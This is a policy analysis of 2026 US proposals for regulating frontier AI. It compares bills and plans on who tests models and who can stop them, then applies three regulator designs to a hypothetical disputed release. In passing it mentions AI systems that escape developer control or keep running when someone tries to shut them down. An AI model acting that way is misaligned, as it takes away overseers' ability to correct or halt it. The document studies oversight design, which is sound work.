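The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the Commerce Department, tests advanced models that developers choose to share with it. CAISI has no statute of its own, so a Commerce Secretary can reorganize it or change its work. A discussion draft from June 2026 would have established CAISI in law and let the Secretary choose its director, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*.

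On 2 June, President Trump ordered agencies to design a system in which developers can give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. The order says it does not authorize compulsory licensing or approval, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Yet in the same month the administration used export controls to hold back Anthropic's Fable 5, so in practice developers sometimes face compulsory restrictions even though the system is formally voluntary.

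In September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press, but nobody can enforce it in court.

The binding rules come from the states. Tam's *United States*, a lawyer's overview of the subject, describes three main laws. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to disclose their safety frameworks and report critical incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Starting in 2028, Illinois will require an annual independent audit to check whether developers comply.

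The administration has tried to weaken such laws without going through Congress. A December 2025 executive order created a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court. The order also cut off some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI rules. On 1 July 2026, two days after *Slaughter*, the FTC voted 2–0 to seek comment on a policy statement under which federal regulation would override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's AI Act. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no power to override state law (Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026)). With no Democrats left on the commission, nobody inside it published a dissent.

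### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed bill is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on 23 July with four other members, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. It had 11 co-sponsors from both parties by November. It sorts companies into three tiers, and each tier also has the duties of the one below:

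- A frontier developer has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It must publish a report on each new model and tell the government about a critical safety incident within 72 hours.
- A large frontier developer has also taken in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past three years. It must publish a safety framework, follow it, and hire an outside auditor each year to check that it did.
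- A very large frontier developer has taken in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion in that time. It must also hire an independent verification organization (IVO), a private assessor with a government licence, to judge whether its precautions are good enough.

The third duty is meant to stop a company from satisfying the law with a weak framework of its own. Under the FRONTIER Act, the government would set minimum requirements, and the IVO would assess whether the company had reached "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines these as precautions good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is roughly a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or destroying more than $1 billion of property, in one incident. Weighing benefits against such a risk is difficult, and a second assessor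 could not easily re-check the judgement.

The government could raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them. This seems a mistake, because better algorithms let a company build an equally dangerous model with less computing power, and the bill itself directs officials to consider improvements in algorithms and hardware.

#### An office under the Commerce Secretary

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the rules, license the IVOs and receive incident reports. The Commerce Secretary would appoint this official without a Senate vote. The bill gives the official no fixed term or protection from dismissal, so the President could control the office through the Secretary.

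Congress may still be able to protect an official at this level from being fired, because the Supreme Court has not overruled its 1886 decision allowing such protection for inferior officers appointed by a department head. But that protection would achieve little under this bill, because only the Secretary can stop a model. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary but can ignore the advice.

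*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* objects that the office's only basis is a single line in the bill's definitions, even though the Under Secretary would have to write several sets of rules within 180 days. The office could charge large developers only enough to cover the cost of registering them, so its other work would depend on funding that Congress votes on each year. A President who disliked the law could propose a tiny budget and appoint someone who did as little as possible, much as happened at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau.

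#### Who hires the IVO

Each very large developer would choose and pay its own IVO. The bill has several safeguards against lenient assessments:

- The IVO must send a report at least every six months to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't soften it first.
- An IVO that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours.
- The Under Secretary can order an extra assessment to reproduce or validate earlier findings.
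- An IVO can lose its licence if it is no longer independent of the industry, or if a model it verified was not safe enough and it had failed to point out the problem.

The first two would have helped at Boeing, where warnings stayed inside the company, but none of them removes the IVO's financial reason to please its client. The bill lets a developer replace a strict IVO with a milder one when the contract ends. Probably only a few companies will reach the top tier, so losing one client could ruin an IVO.

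The bill also shields IVOs from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they assessed. A victim would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Perhaps no firm would accept the work without this protection, because one lawsuit could bankrupt it. But the threat of being sued is one of the main reasons ordinary auditors are careful, and under the bill an IVO's main reason would be the risk of losing its licence.

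Even so, supporters think the auditing provisions are strong. Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that works on AI auditing, called the bill the "strongest ai safety proposal to date" in a statement archived by Capitol Releases. Congress could keep most of the scheme and fix its main weakness by having the Under Secretary assign the IVOs and pay them from a compulsory fee.

#### Stopping a model

The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. An order would go through these steps:

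1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and issues a provisional order, which lasts up to 45 days. The developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent.
2. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request and has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.
3. The Secretary can then issue a final order with written reasons. It lasts 90 days, and each renewal needs a new finding.
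4. The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, which can set it aside if it is arbitrary or unlawful.

Before a final order, courts could hear only constitutional challenges. A Secretary could therefore hold back a model for six weeks before any judge examined the evidence, which might be long enough for a rival to take the market. But a judge with no technical staff may be poorly equipped to assess an urgent danger in a few days. The bill compensates a little for the delay in court review by requiring the Secretary to send Congress a copy of every order within three days.

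This section of the bill would also be the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If it had been law in June, the administration could not have used export controls against Fable 5 on that ground, though it might still have used them for another stated reason, such as the danger of foreign spying. The limit would make arbitrary restrictions harder, but it would not stop a Secretary from refusing to act against a friendly company.

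State attorneys general could provide some protection against inaction. They could opt in to receive incident and assessment reports, and then sue developers for up to $1 million per violation per day. The President can't dismiss them, so they may be the most independent enforcers in the bill. But a suit by the US Attorney General over the same violations would put a state's case on hold, so an administration that wanted to protect a developer could file its own suit and pursue it slowly. States also couldn't issue emergency orders.

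### Whether state laws survive

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing, or incident reporting. States could still protect children, regulate businesses that use AI, and apply general laws such as those on fraud. The sponsors' summary names existing laws in California, New York and Illinois as targets (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act*), although the word "new" could be read to exempt them.

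The most disputed part of the bill is its preemption, or overriding, of state law. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) judged the June draft to be the best federal framework yet for frontier AI but thought its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good. The July bill is narrower but, unlike the draft, sets no end date for preemption. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, objected even to the draft's three-year limit, saying at a debate on 1 December that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

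Matt Schruers, who heads a trade association for technology companies, replied that differing state rules can contradict each other and that small businesses suffer most from the cost. His example was laws that make a website verify users' ages but limit the personal data it may collect to do so. This is a good argument for national rules on websites, but it's weaker for catastrophic risk, because the state laws on it cover only large firms and a developer can usually meet the strictest state's rules everywhere.

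*Slaughter* is another reason to keep state laws. A President can make a federal regulator inactive by choosing its head, and if Congress had also blocked the states, nobody would be left to enforce the rules. A state could pass a bad law or favour a local company, but fifty state governments are harder to capture or shut down at once than a single office in the Commerce Department.

On 19 November, Trahan published a revised plan with "floor preemption", under which the federal law would override only state laws that are less protective. Someone would have to decide which laws those are, which could be hard if, for example, a state required more audits but less public reporting. The revision would also expand incident reporting and add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes,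 and Lau and colleagues report that Trahan may go ahead without him.

### Other plans based in the executive branch

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, two Democrats and a Republican, also published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November. It would require safety frameworks, incident reports and outside checks, with civil penalties and emergency authority to stop a dangerous model. In the announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs called it "a floor – not a ceiling" for state law. The three have not introduced a bill and are still asking experts for comments. Senator Mark Warner has used the same name for a different proposal, in which the National Institute of Standards and Technology, another part of the Commerce Department, would lead model testing.

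Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft bill that Anthropic has privately sent to members of Congress, based on a framework it published in June. A developer falls under the framework only if it has a very large model and passes one of two financial thresholds: annual AI revenue above $500 million, or annual AI research spending above $1 billion. Under the draft bill, outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly review each developer and report imminent risks within 72 hours. The bill would also override some state laws on the same three subjects as the FRONTIER Act.

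The draft differs most from the FRONTIER Act in how the government could stop a model. Only the Commerce Department could suspend one, and it would first have to persuade a federal judge in Washington. The model would have to pose a near-term risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Because the President can't dismiss a judge, this would protect developers from a hostile administration better than the FRONTIER Act does. But it would protect the public less, because the judge couldn't act until a political appointee requested a suspension.

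Anthropic's position has been changing quickly. In June its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that the company had until then concentrated on measures such as transparency laws because they "felt like all that was possible". On 30 November he outlined much stronger measures in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), companies would have to assess risks before training a model or using it internally, evaluators with "employee-like access" would work inside the companies, and the government could block models it deemed unsafe. Developers might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor.

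The power to block models appears broader than the one in the private draft. The waiting period could also disadvantage Anthropic, so the outline is better evidence of sincerity than a call for transparency would be. Amodei says Anthropic has already delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

OpenAI's plan would build on CAISI, which could be quicker than creating a new office because CAISI already tests models and works with developers. But CAISI is a unit of the Commerce Department and has to follow the Secretary's orders, a weakness the plan shares with the others in this family.

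The Commerce Department is also poorly suited to house a safety regulator because its job includes promoting American business. The Civil Aeronautics Board had a similar dual role and protected the established airlines. Commerce licensed the sale of advanced chips to China after lobbying by Nvidia. Supporters of housing the regulator there can fairly reply that the department already has the government's main team of AI testers, and that a new agency would take years to build one.

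### Government examiners

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) wants government examiners to inspect developers, much as federal examiners inspect banks, rather than have developers pay private assessors. Examiners would not risk losing a client by being too strict, because developers could not replace them.

A bill from Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, also relies on government staff. Their American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November, would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a covered model before its first release and after substantial changes. The NSA would look for capabilities that could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It would have 30 days for the review, which could be extended by another 30, and developers would generally have to carry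 out its recommendations before release.

Gottheimer argues that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk. He is probably right about the clearances, since testing whether a model can help build weapons may require secret knowledge of how to build them. He is less persuasive on capacity. The usual objection to government reviews is that the government can't hire enough people who understand frontier models, because developers pay far more, and private testers can also offer higher salaries than the NSA can.

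Under the bill, a developer could release its model if the government missed the deadline. This would stop officials from blocking a company by doing nothing, but a President could let a dangerous model through by keeping the review team too small to finish on time. Outsiders would also find it hard to detect favouritism in secret reviews. Examiners would not rely on the developers for money, but they would still face political pressure if their jobs depended on the President's goodwill.

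### A private body on FINRA's model

Google and Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, have proposed an industry body similar to FINRA, and the Treasury has backed a version of the idea. If Congress copied FINRA closely, developers would have to join and fund the body, which would write and enforce rules under a government agency's supervision.

Critics object that the members would be regulating themselves. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, whereas a frontier AI body might have fewer than ten, and each would provide a large share of its income. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Amodei warned in his November essay that people should not trust big technology companies to regulate themselves. The objection is sound, even though Amodei competes with Google.

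Supporters reply that a private body could pay salaries closer to the industry's and change technical rules faster than a department. Those are real advantages, especially when a test can be out of date within months, but they don't require companies to control the board. Auditors don't control the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, for example, even though it is private.

Thomas's design in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* also tries to limit the President's influence, by letting only the board remove its own members. Thomas argues that formal independence should no longer decide which agency supervises such a body, because after *Slaughter* the President can control a commission as well as a department. Congress could then choose the supervisor for its expertise, staff and legal powers.

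Thomas is right that a commission has lost its main advantage, but it still has some smaller ones. Its members have to vote, whereas a secretary can reverse a policy alone and in private. A party-balance rule leaves room for a dissenter if the President fills the seat, and some commissions can go to court without the Justice Department. A commission would therefore be a better supervisor than an equally expert department, at least while it had members from both parties. But no existing commission knows much about frontier AI, so his conclusion may hold in practice.

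### Bans and charters

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in both houses in September. It would bar the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until Congress sets up a federal agency to protect the public, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The bill's criteria for superintelligence include the ability to speed up AI research, break into secured systems, and keep running when a person tries to shut it down.

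The pause would make developers want the agency to exist as soon as possible. Under most of the other proposals, they gain from delay because they can carry on while Congress argues. But the pause would also give them a strong reason to lobby for a weak agency, since any agency that satisfied the statute would end the pause.

Amodei objects that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build the technology first and the world would lose its benefits. In reply to Amodei's outline, Casar said that Congress must ban "AI too powerful for humans to control" and that merely slowing down is not enough. They disagree partly about whether developers can make such systems safe. If developers can't, it matters little how well Congress designs the regulator that approves the systems.

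Representative Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act, a framework she released in October, is modelled on the licensing of national banks. A company worth $1 billion or more would need Congress's approval to operate, and a new National AI Charter Authority would approve smaller ones. Charters would last ten years. High-risk systems would have to pass tests in government facilities before release, and no company could own both AI systems and the infrastructure they run on. Charter fees would fund the authority, and a bipartisan council of state attorneys general would advise it (Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026)).

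Because there would be only one regulator, a developer could not switch to a friendlier one, as Countrywide did. But the framework would turn the renewal of every large charter into a political contest and give companies a strong incentive to donate to members of Congress. It might also give the President more power. If Congress approved charters by passing laws, he could veto a renewal, as Andrew Jackson did with the Second Bank of the United States in 1832. The framework does not define an "AI company", so it is unclear how many businesses would need a charter. Jayapal argues that operating such a powerful business should depend on public permission.

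### The proposals compared

The table covers the plans that are detailed enough to compare. A dash means that a point is unclear from the plan's announcements and legal summaries.

| Proposal and status | Who runs it | Money | Who tests or assesses | Who can stop a model | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, introduced July | Under Secretary; Commerce Secretary appoints and can dismiss | Annual vote of Congress; fee for registration only | Licensed IVO; developer chooses and pays | Commerce Secretary | Overridden in three areas; only weaker ones in Trahan's revision |
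| SAFE AI Act, outline | – | – | Outside reviewers | Federal government, in an emergency | Stronger ones stand |
| Anthropic's draft bill, private | Commerce Department | – | Outside evaluators on a Commerce register | Federal judge, at Commerce's request | Some overridden |
| American AI Security Act, introduced November | Commerce writes the rules | – | NSA staff | NSA, through its recommendations | – |
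| Body copied from FINRA, idea only | Private board | Members' fees | The body's own examiners | The body, by expelling a member | – |
| National AI Charter Act, framework | New Charter Authority | Charter fees | Government facilities | Federal government, by refusing approval | – |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced September | Federal agency still to be created | – | – | Banned or paused by the statute itself | – |

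The plans differ widely in who can decide to stop a model, but under the first four, a President could prevent that decision through officials he can dismiss. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is the only plan under which development stays paused if the executive does nothing.

### What Congress might pass

None of these proposals is law. The bills will lapse when the present Congress ends in early January, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, so they could pass a bill in the House without Republican votes but would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes usually needed in the Senate.

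In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thinks 60 Senate votes are probably within reach, because several Republican senators already favour AI rules. A veto is a bigger obstacle, because overriding one takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes. Even if no Democrat defects, that requires at least 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Wiblin expects it to be hard to win that many without weakening a bill until it is not especially useful.

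He sees better prospects for narrower measures, such as incident reporting and whistleblower protection, and for provisions that Congress attaches to bills it has to pass anyway. Whistleblower protection would be a useful start, because employees may be the only people who know that a developer has misled its assessor. They could report that to Congress or a state attorney general even if the President's appointees did not want to hear it. *Congress moves at tech pace* criticizes the FRONTIER Act for leaving out the whistleblower protections that were in the June draft.

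## Three designs for an AI regulator tested on one case

This section compares the proposals by applying each to the same hypothetical hard decision. The officials' powers are taken mostly from a bill and published plans. No AI regulator has faced such a decision, so the claims about how people would behave under pressure are inferred from other industries.

### The case

A developer wants to release a new model within two weeks, before a rival releases its own. Two evaluators have tested whether the model can break into the control systems of a power grid without human help. The one the developer pays concludes that it can't. The other reports that the model succeeded in 4 of 20 simulated attacks. The White House wants the release to go ahead. The regulator's lead examiner, who has to advise on which evaluator is right, has a job offer from the developer.

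The three designs are a Commerce Department office with licensed independent verification organizations (IVOs), a private self-regulatory organization (SRO) under a government supervisor, and a new commission with its own examiners.

### A Commerce Department office

Under the FRONTIER Act, the U.S. House bill from July, the disagreement would not delay the release. The developer's evaluator would be an IVO that it had hired. The Under Secretary for AI Security could bring in the second evaluator by ordering an extra assessment to check the IVO's findings. The bill doesn't say who would pay for that assessment. If an assessment report recommends changes, the developer has 14 days to tell the IVO what it will do about them. It can release the model in the meantime unless its own published safety framework forbids that.

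If the second evaluator thinks a catastrophe is imminent, it must refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary. The Secretary, whom the President can dismiss, then decides alone, whatever the Under Secretary advises. A Secretary who doesn't want to act can cite the developer's evaluator and say that no catastrophe is imminent. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes private verification and supports the bill, wants the government to be able to make companies fix known weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent.

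If the Secretary did nothing, there would be almost no record of it. He has to publish final orders and send every order to Congress, but he doesn't have to explain why he didn't issue one. A lawsuit over his inaction would probably fail, because courts can order an agency to do what the law requires, but the bill says only that the Secretary "may" issue an order. The developer must publish a redacted version of each regular assessment report within 30 days, which would probably be after the release. The bill doesn't clearly require this for extra assessments.

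A state attorney general who had opted in to receive the reports could still sue. The bill requires the developer to follow its own framework, so if the framework rules out releasing a model with this capability, the state could ask for an injunction. The state would have to show that the second evaluator was right, and the US Attorney General could put the case on hold by filing his own. Trahan's November revision would let stricter state laws stand, so a state could require more than the developer's framework does. She had not released the revision's text by 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

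The lead examiner would have to step aside. Section 208 of the federal criminal code bars federal employees from working on a matter that affects the finances of a company they are negotiating with for a job. But a political appointee could choose her replacement, and the ban doesn't cover an examiner who merely hopes for an offer.

Giving another department the power to stop models would not necessarily help. Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown, but only of systems that earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). A new model would therefore not be covered. The President can also dismiss the Secretary of Homeland Security.

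### A supervised SRO

In Thomas's plan, a model has to pass the SRO's safety evaluations before the developer can deploy it, so the developer would have to wait while the evaluators disagreed. Because the SRO's own staff do the testing, the second evaluator would work for the SRO, and the developer could offer its own evaluator's report only as evidence.

A charge on companies that sell computing power would fund the SRO, and those companies would pass the cost on to their customers. The developer couldn't threaten the SRO's income by withholding a fee. This protection is weaker against a company like Google, which both sells computing power and develops frontier models.

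If the developer contested the finding, the staff would first try to negotiate a settlement, with terms such as extra testing or closer monitoring. The developer would be eager to settle because every week of delay helps its rival. If they couldn't agree, the case would go to a formal hearing and then to the board, where independent governors would outnumber industry governors by two or three.

One of the industry governors might work for the rival. Thomas expects rivalry to help enforcement, because members want their competitors examined closely. In this case, rivalry would also give that governor a reason to oppose the release even if the model were safe. The plan should require governors to step aside when their own company has a stake in the outcome, but it doesn't. It also sets no deadline for a decision.

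The President couldn't dismiss the governors, but he could dismiss the head of the supervising agency, which would hear the developer's appeal. He could therefore get the model released by having the agency overturn the board's decision. The agency would have to make a formal decision to do this, whereas under the FRONTIER Act the Secretary could allow the release by doing nothing.

The SRO might have no way to challenge the supervisor. In 2005 a federal appeals court held that FINRA's predecessor could not sue the SEC for overturning one of its disciplinary decisions. Congress could give an AI body the right to sue. The supervisor could also pressure the board more gradually, since it would approve the budget and could veto new governors.

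Section 208 does not cover the SRO's private employees, so the SRO would need its own rule to remove the lead examiner from the case. Thomas suggests paying engineers about $1 million a year, which would make the developer's offer less tempting. The KPMG scandal suggests that industry jobs can still tempt a private overseer's staff, though this is an inference from accounting to AI. Thomas doesn't say what the SRO would publish about a disputed evaluation.

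### A commission with its own examiners

The third design is a five-member commission. At most three members could come from one party, and the President could dismiss any member at will. A statute would set the levy that developers must pay, and career civil servants would examine the models. The closest published plan is ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, which proposes permanent government examiners modelled on the Federal Reserve teams that supervise the largest banks. Under ARI's plan, Congress could put the examiners in an existing department.

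The commission's examiners could repeat the disputed test themselves. The statute would determine whether the developer could release the model in the meantime. ARI thinks a developer should halt deployment during any dispute over whether a safety precaution is good enough. Under that rule, the White House would need a majority of commissioners to approve the release. Without that rule, a majority would have to vote to stop the release, so the developer could release the model if the commissioners tied or lacked a quorum.

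The President could tell the commissioners how to vote and dismiss those who refused. If three loyal members were already in office, he could quickly get the vote he wanted. But if he had to dismiss so many that the commission lost its quorum, it couldn't approve anything, and the halt would continue until the Senate confirmed replacements. If a member of the other party remained in office, that member could publish a dissent describing the second evaluator's results.

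Developers would have to pay the assessment, and the commission wouldn't lose its funding if Congress failed to pass a budget. However, the CFPB's experience suggests that a hostile chair might collect or spend very little, so the statute would have to require the commission to collect the assessment and spend the money.

A vote to approve the model would be easier to challenge in court than a Secretary's silence, because judges can overturn an arbitrary decision. But federal courts hear cases only from people who can show a concrete injury, and someone who fears a future cyberattack might not qualify. A state that operates part of the power grid would have a better chance.

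Section 208 would remove the lead examiner from the case under this design too. But staff might be more tempted by industry jobs than under the other two designs, because civil servants earn much less than the developer could offer. Patent examiners were more lenient towards firms that later hired them. It is reasonable to infer that AI examiners might be too, since they would also decide whether to approve a possible employer's product.

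The table shows how the designs would handle the original case.

| | Commerce office | Supervised SRO | Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| While the evaluators disagree | The developer can release the model | The developer waits | Depends on the statute |
| Who decides | Commerce Secretary | Board, then the supervising agency | Majority of commissioners |
| Whom the President can dismiss | The Secretary | Head of the supervising agency | Every commissioner |
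| Who pays for testing | Developer; unclear for the extra assessment | Companies that sell computing power | Developers, through a compulsory assessment |
| What the White House needs to get the release | Inaction by the Secretary | A formal decision overturning the board | A majority vote, if there is a halt rule |
| What the public sees | Redacted regular assessments, perhaps after the release | Not specified | Votes, reasons and dissents, if the statute requires them |
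| Who can go to court | States, if the developer broke its framework | Developer; probably not the SRO | Anyone with a concrete injury |

The Commerce office offers the weakest protection in this case, mainly because the developer can release the model unless someone acts to stop it. A commission without a halt rule would have the same weakness.

### When the White House wants a safe model blocked

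Now suppose that both evaluators agree the model is safe, but the developer has criticized the President and the White House wants to stop the release.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could issue a provisional order without any technical assessment. He could choose the officer who heard the developer's objections, and he would have to tell Congress about the order but would not have to publish it.

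The Secretary couldn't issue another provisional order on the same facts. If he made the order final, he would probably lose in court because both evaluators were against him. The developer might therefore be delayed by only 45 days, the limit for a provisional order, but its rival could release first.

The SRO's board could clear the model, and the President couldn't dismiss the governors for doing so. But Thomas would also let the supervising agency enforce the rules, so it could act against the developer directly. The rival's governor might welcome that. The board's decision would still be good evidence for the developer in court, since most of the governors would have no business ties to the industry.

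At the commission, the halt rule that restrained the President in the original case would now help him. His appointees could keep disputing the model's safety precautions. He could also dismiss enough commissioners to leave it without a quorum, and then nobody could clear the model.

Under the American AI Security Act, a developer may release its model if the government misses its deadline. This rule would help the developer here, but it would not help the public in the original case.

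A short halt followed by a judge's decision would handle both cases better. ARI proposes something similar for emergency orders, which would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend them. The court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. The order would stay in effect while the judge decided, up to a fixed limit.

That would protect the safe model well, because the government would soon have to produce evidence it didn't have. This approach would stop the dangerous model only if the halt began automatically when an evaluator reported a serious capability, and if someone other than a political appointee, such as a state attorney general, could ask for the extension. ARI would give the emergency power only to senior federal officials. Automatic halts would be expensive for developers if evaluators raised many false alarms.

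### Protections that survive dismissal at will

Some protections don't depend on whether the President can dismiss the regulator's leaders. Congress could add most of them to any of the three designs, though no single protection is reliable on its own.

#### Evaluators and published reasons

Congress could let the regulator assign evaluators and pay them from a compulsory fee. In the last phase of ARI's plan, each developer would choose one accredited evaluator for each type of risk and the government would assign another. Assigned evaluators would also help a company that was out of favour, because a Secretary couldn't dismiss their findings as the work of the company's own contractor. Developers would have to pay the fee and show their secrets to a firm they didn't choose.

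The Gujarat trial is the best evidence for this, but it studied pollution audits, so extending its result to AI is an inference. The system could fail if a political appointee chose evaluators for their views. Assigning evaluators randomly would prevent that, if there were enough qualified firms.

Congress could also require the regulator to give written reasons both when it stops a model and when it rejects an evaluator's warning. Courts generally expect agencies to explain their formal decisions, but not most decisions to do nothing. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar record for important decisions about AI, listing who challenged a decision before it was made and whether the person in charge overrode them. The public would see a summary without the challengers' names, and officials could classify the record's contents but not its existence.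 The paper argues for the idea but does not test it. Still, the rule would suit this case, because the Secretary would have to sign a statement that he had read the second evaluator's report and rejected it.

Writing down reasons takes time, and publishing them could help attackers. Excessive redaction is the obvious way this protection could fail. Under the FRONTIER Act, disputes about what a developer removes from an assessment go to the Under Secretary, whom the Commerce Secretary can dismiss. Officials could also decide first and then write the record to justify the decision.

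#### Contacts and courts

A public log of contacts would show whether the White House or a developer had pressed officials about a case. OIRA already records its meetings on draft rules, but any President could revoke the executive order that requires this, whereas a statute would be harder to undo.

A stronger rule applies when a statute requires a formal hearing on the record. The Administrative Procedure Act then forbids private contacts about the case between the officials deciding it and interested outsiders. A federal appeals court held in 1993 that this ban covers the President and his staff. The FRONTIER Act's expedited hearings don't clearly count as formal hearings, but Congress could say that they do.

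Logging contacts costs little, though it may make companies less willing to discuss problems early and informally. People can also evade a log by using intermediaries. A President might also argue after *Slaughter* that he is allowed to instruct his subordinates privately.

The Administrative Procedure Act already lets courts overturn a regulator's arbitrary decisions. It also lets them compel action that an agency has "unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed", but only where the law requires the agency to act. Congress could make that power useful by replacing "may" with a duty to act. For example, it could require the Secretary to decide within ten days of an evaluator's warning and give reasons. A court could then enforce the deadline and review the reasons.

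More lawsuits would mean more delay, and rivals might use them to slow each other down. Judges may also defer to officials on technical questions, and they can't decide a case if nobody can show a concrete injury.

#### State enforcement

States can make and enforce their own safety laws unless federal law overrides them. This is the only protection here that lets someone outside the federal government and the company decide whether to sue.

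Developers would have to follow more than one set of rules, and most states would need to hire technical experts. Under the November revision, a developer could also delay a case for months by disputing whether the state's law was stricter than the federal one. Congress could reduce the risk of federal obstruction by removing the rule that a suit by the US Attorney General pauses a state's case.

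#### Whistleblowers and career staff

If the developer gave its evaluator a weakened version of the model, no published report would show it, but an employee who knew could reveal it. The FRONTIER Act lacks the June draft's whistleblower protections. ARI would protect whistleblowers by statute and let their reports prompt an extra examination. Obernolte might accept such a provision, since a separate AI package he introduced with Lieu in April supports AI whistleblowers.

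The main drawbacks are that someone must investigate mistaken or malicious complaints and that secrets may leak. The protection would fail if employees could complain only to an official who wanted the release. Congress should also let them complain to its committees or a state attorney general, and let them sue an employer that retaliates.

The regulator's own staff already have some protection. Under federal civil service law, an agency generally needs a reason such as misconduct or poor performance to dismiss a career employee, so the White House couldn't simply fire an examiner for agreeing with the second evaluator. The same law also makes it harder for managers to remove people who do their jobs badly.

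But an appointee could move the examiner to other work, overrule her or eliminate her job in a reorganization. A January 2025 executive order also seeks to place career staff who influence policy in a category with weaker protection. If the examiner lost her job unfairly, her appeal could stall whenever the Merit Systems Protection Board lacked a quorum. Congress could allow her to take her case directly to court when the board has no quorum.
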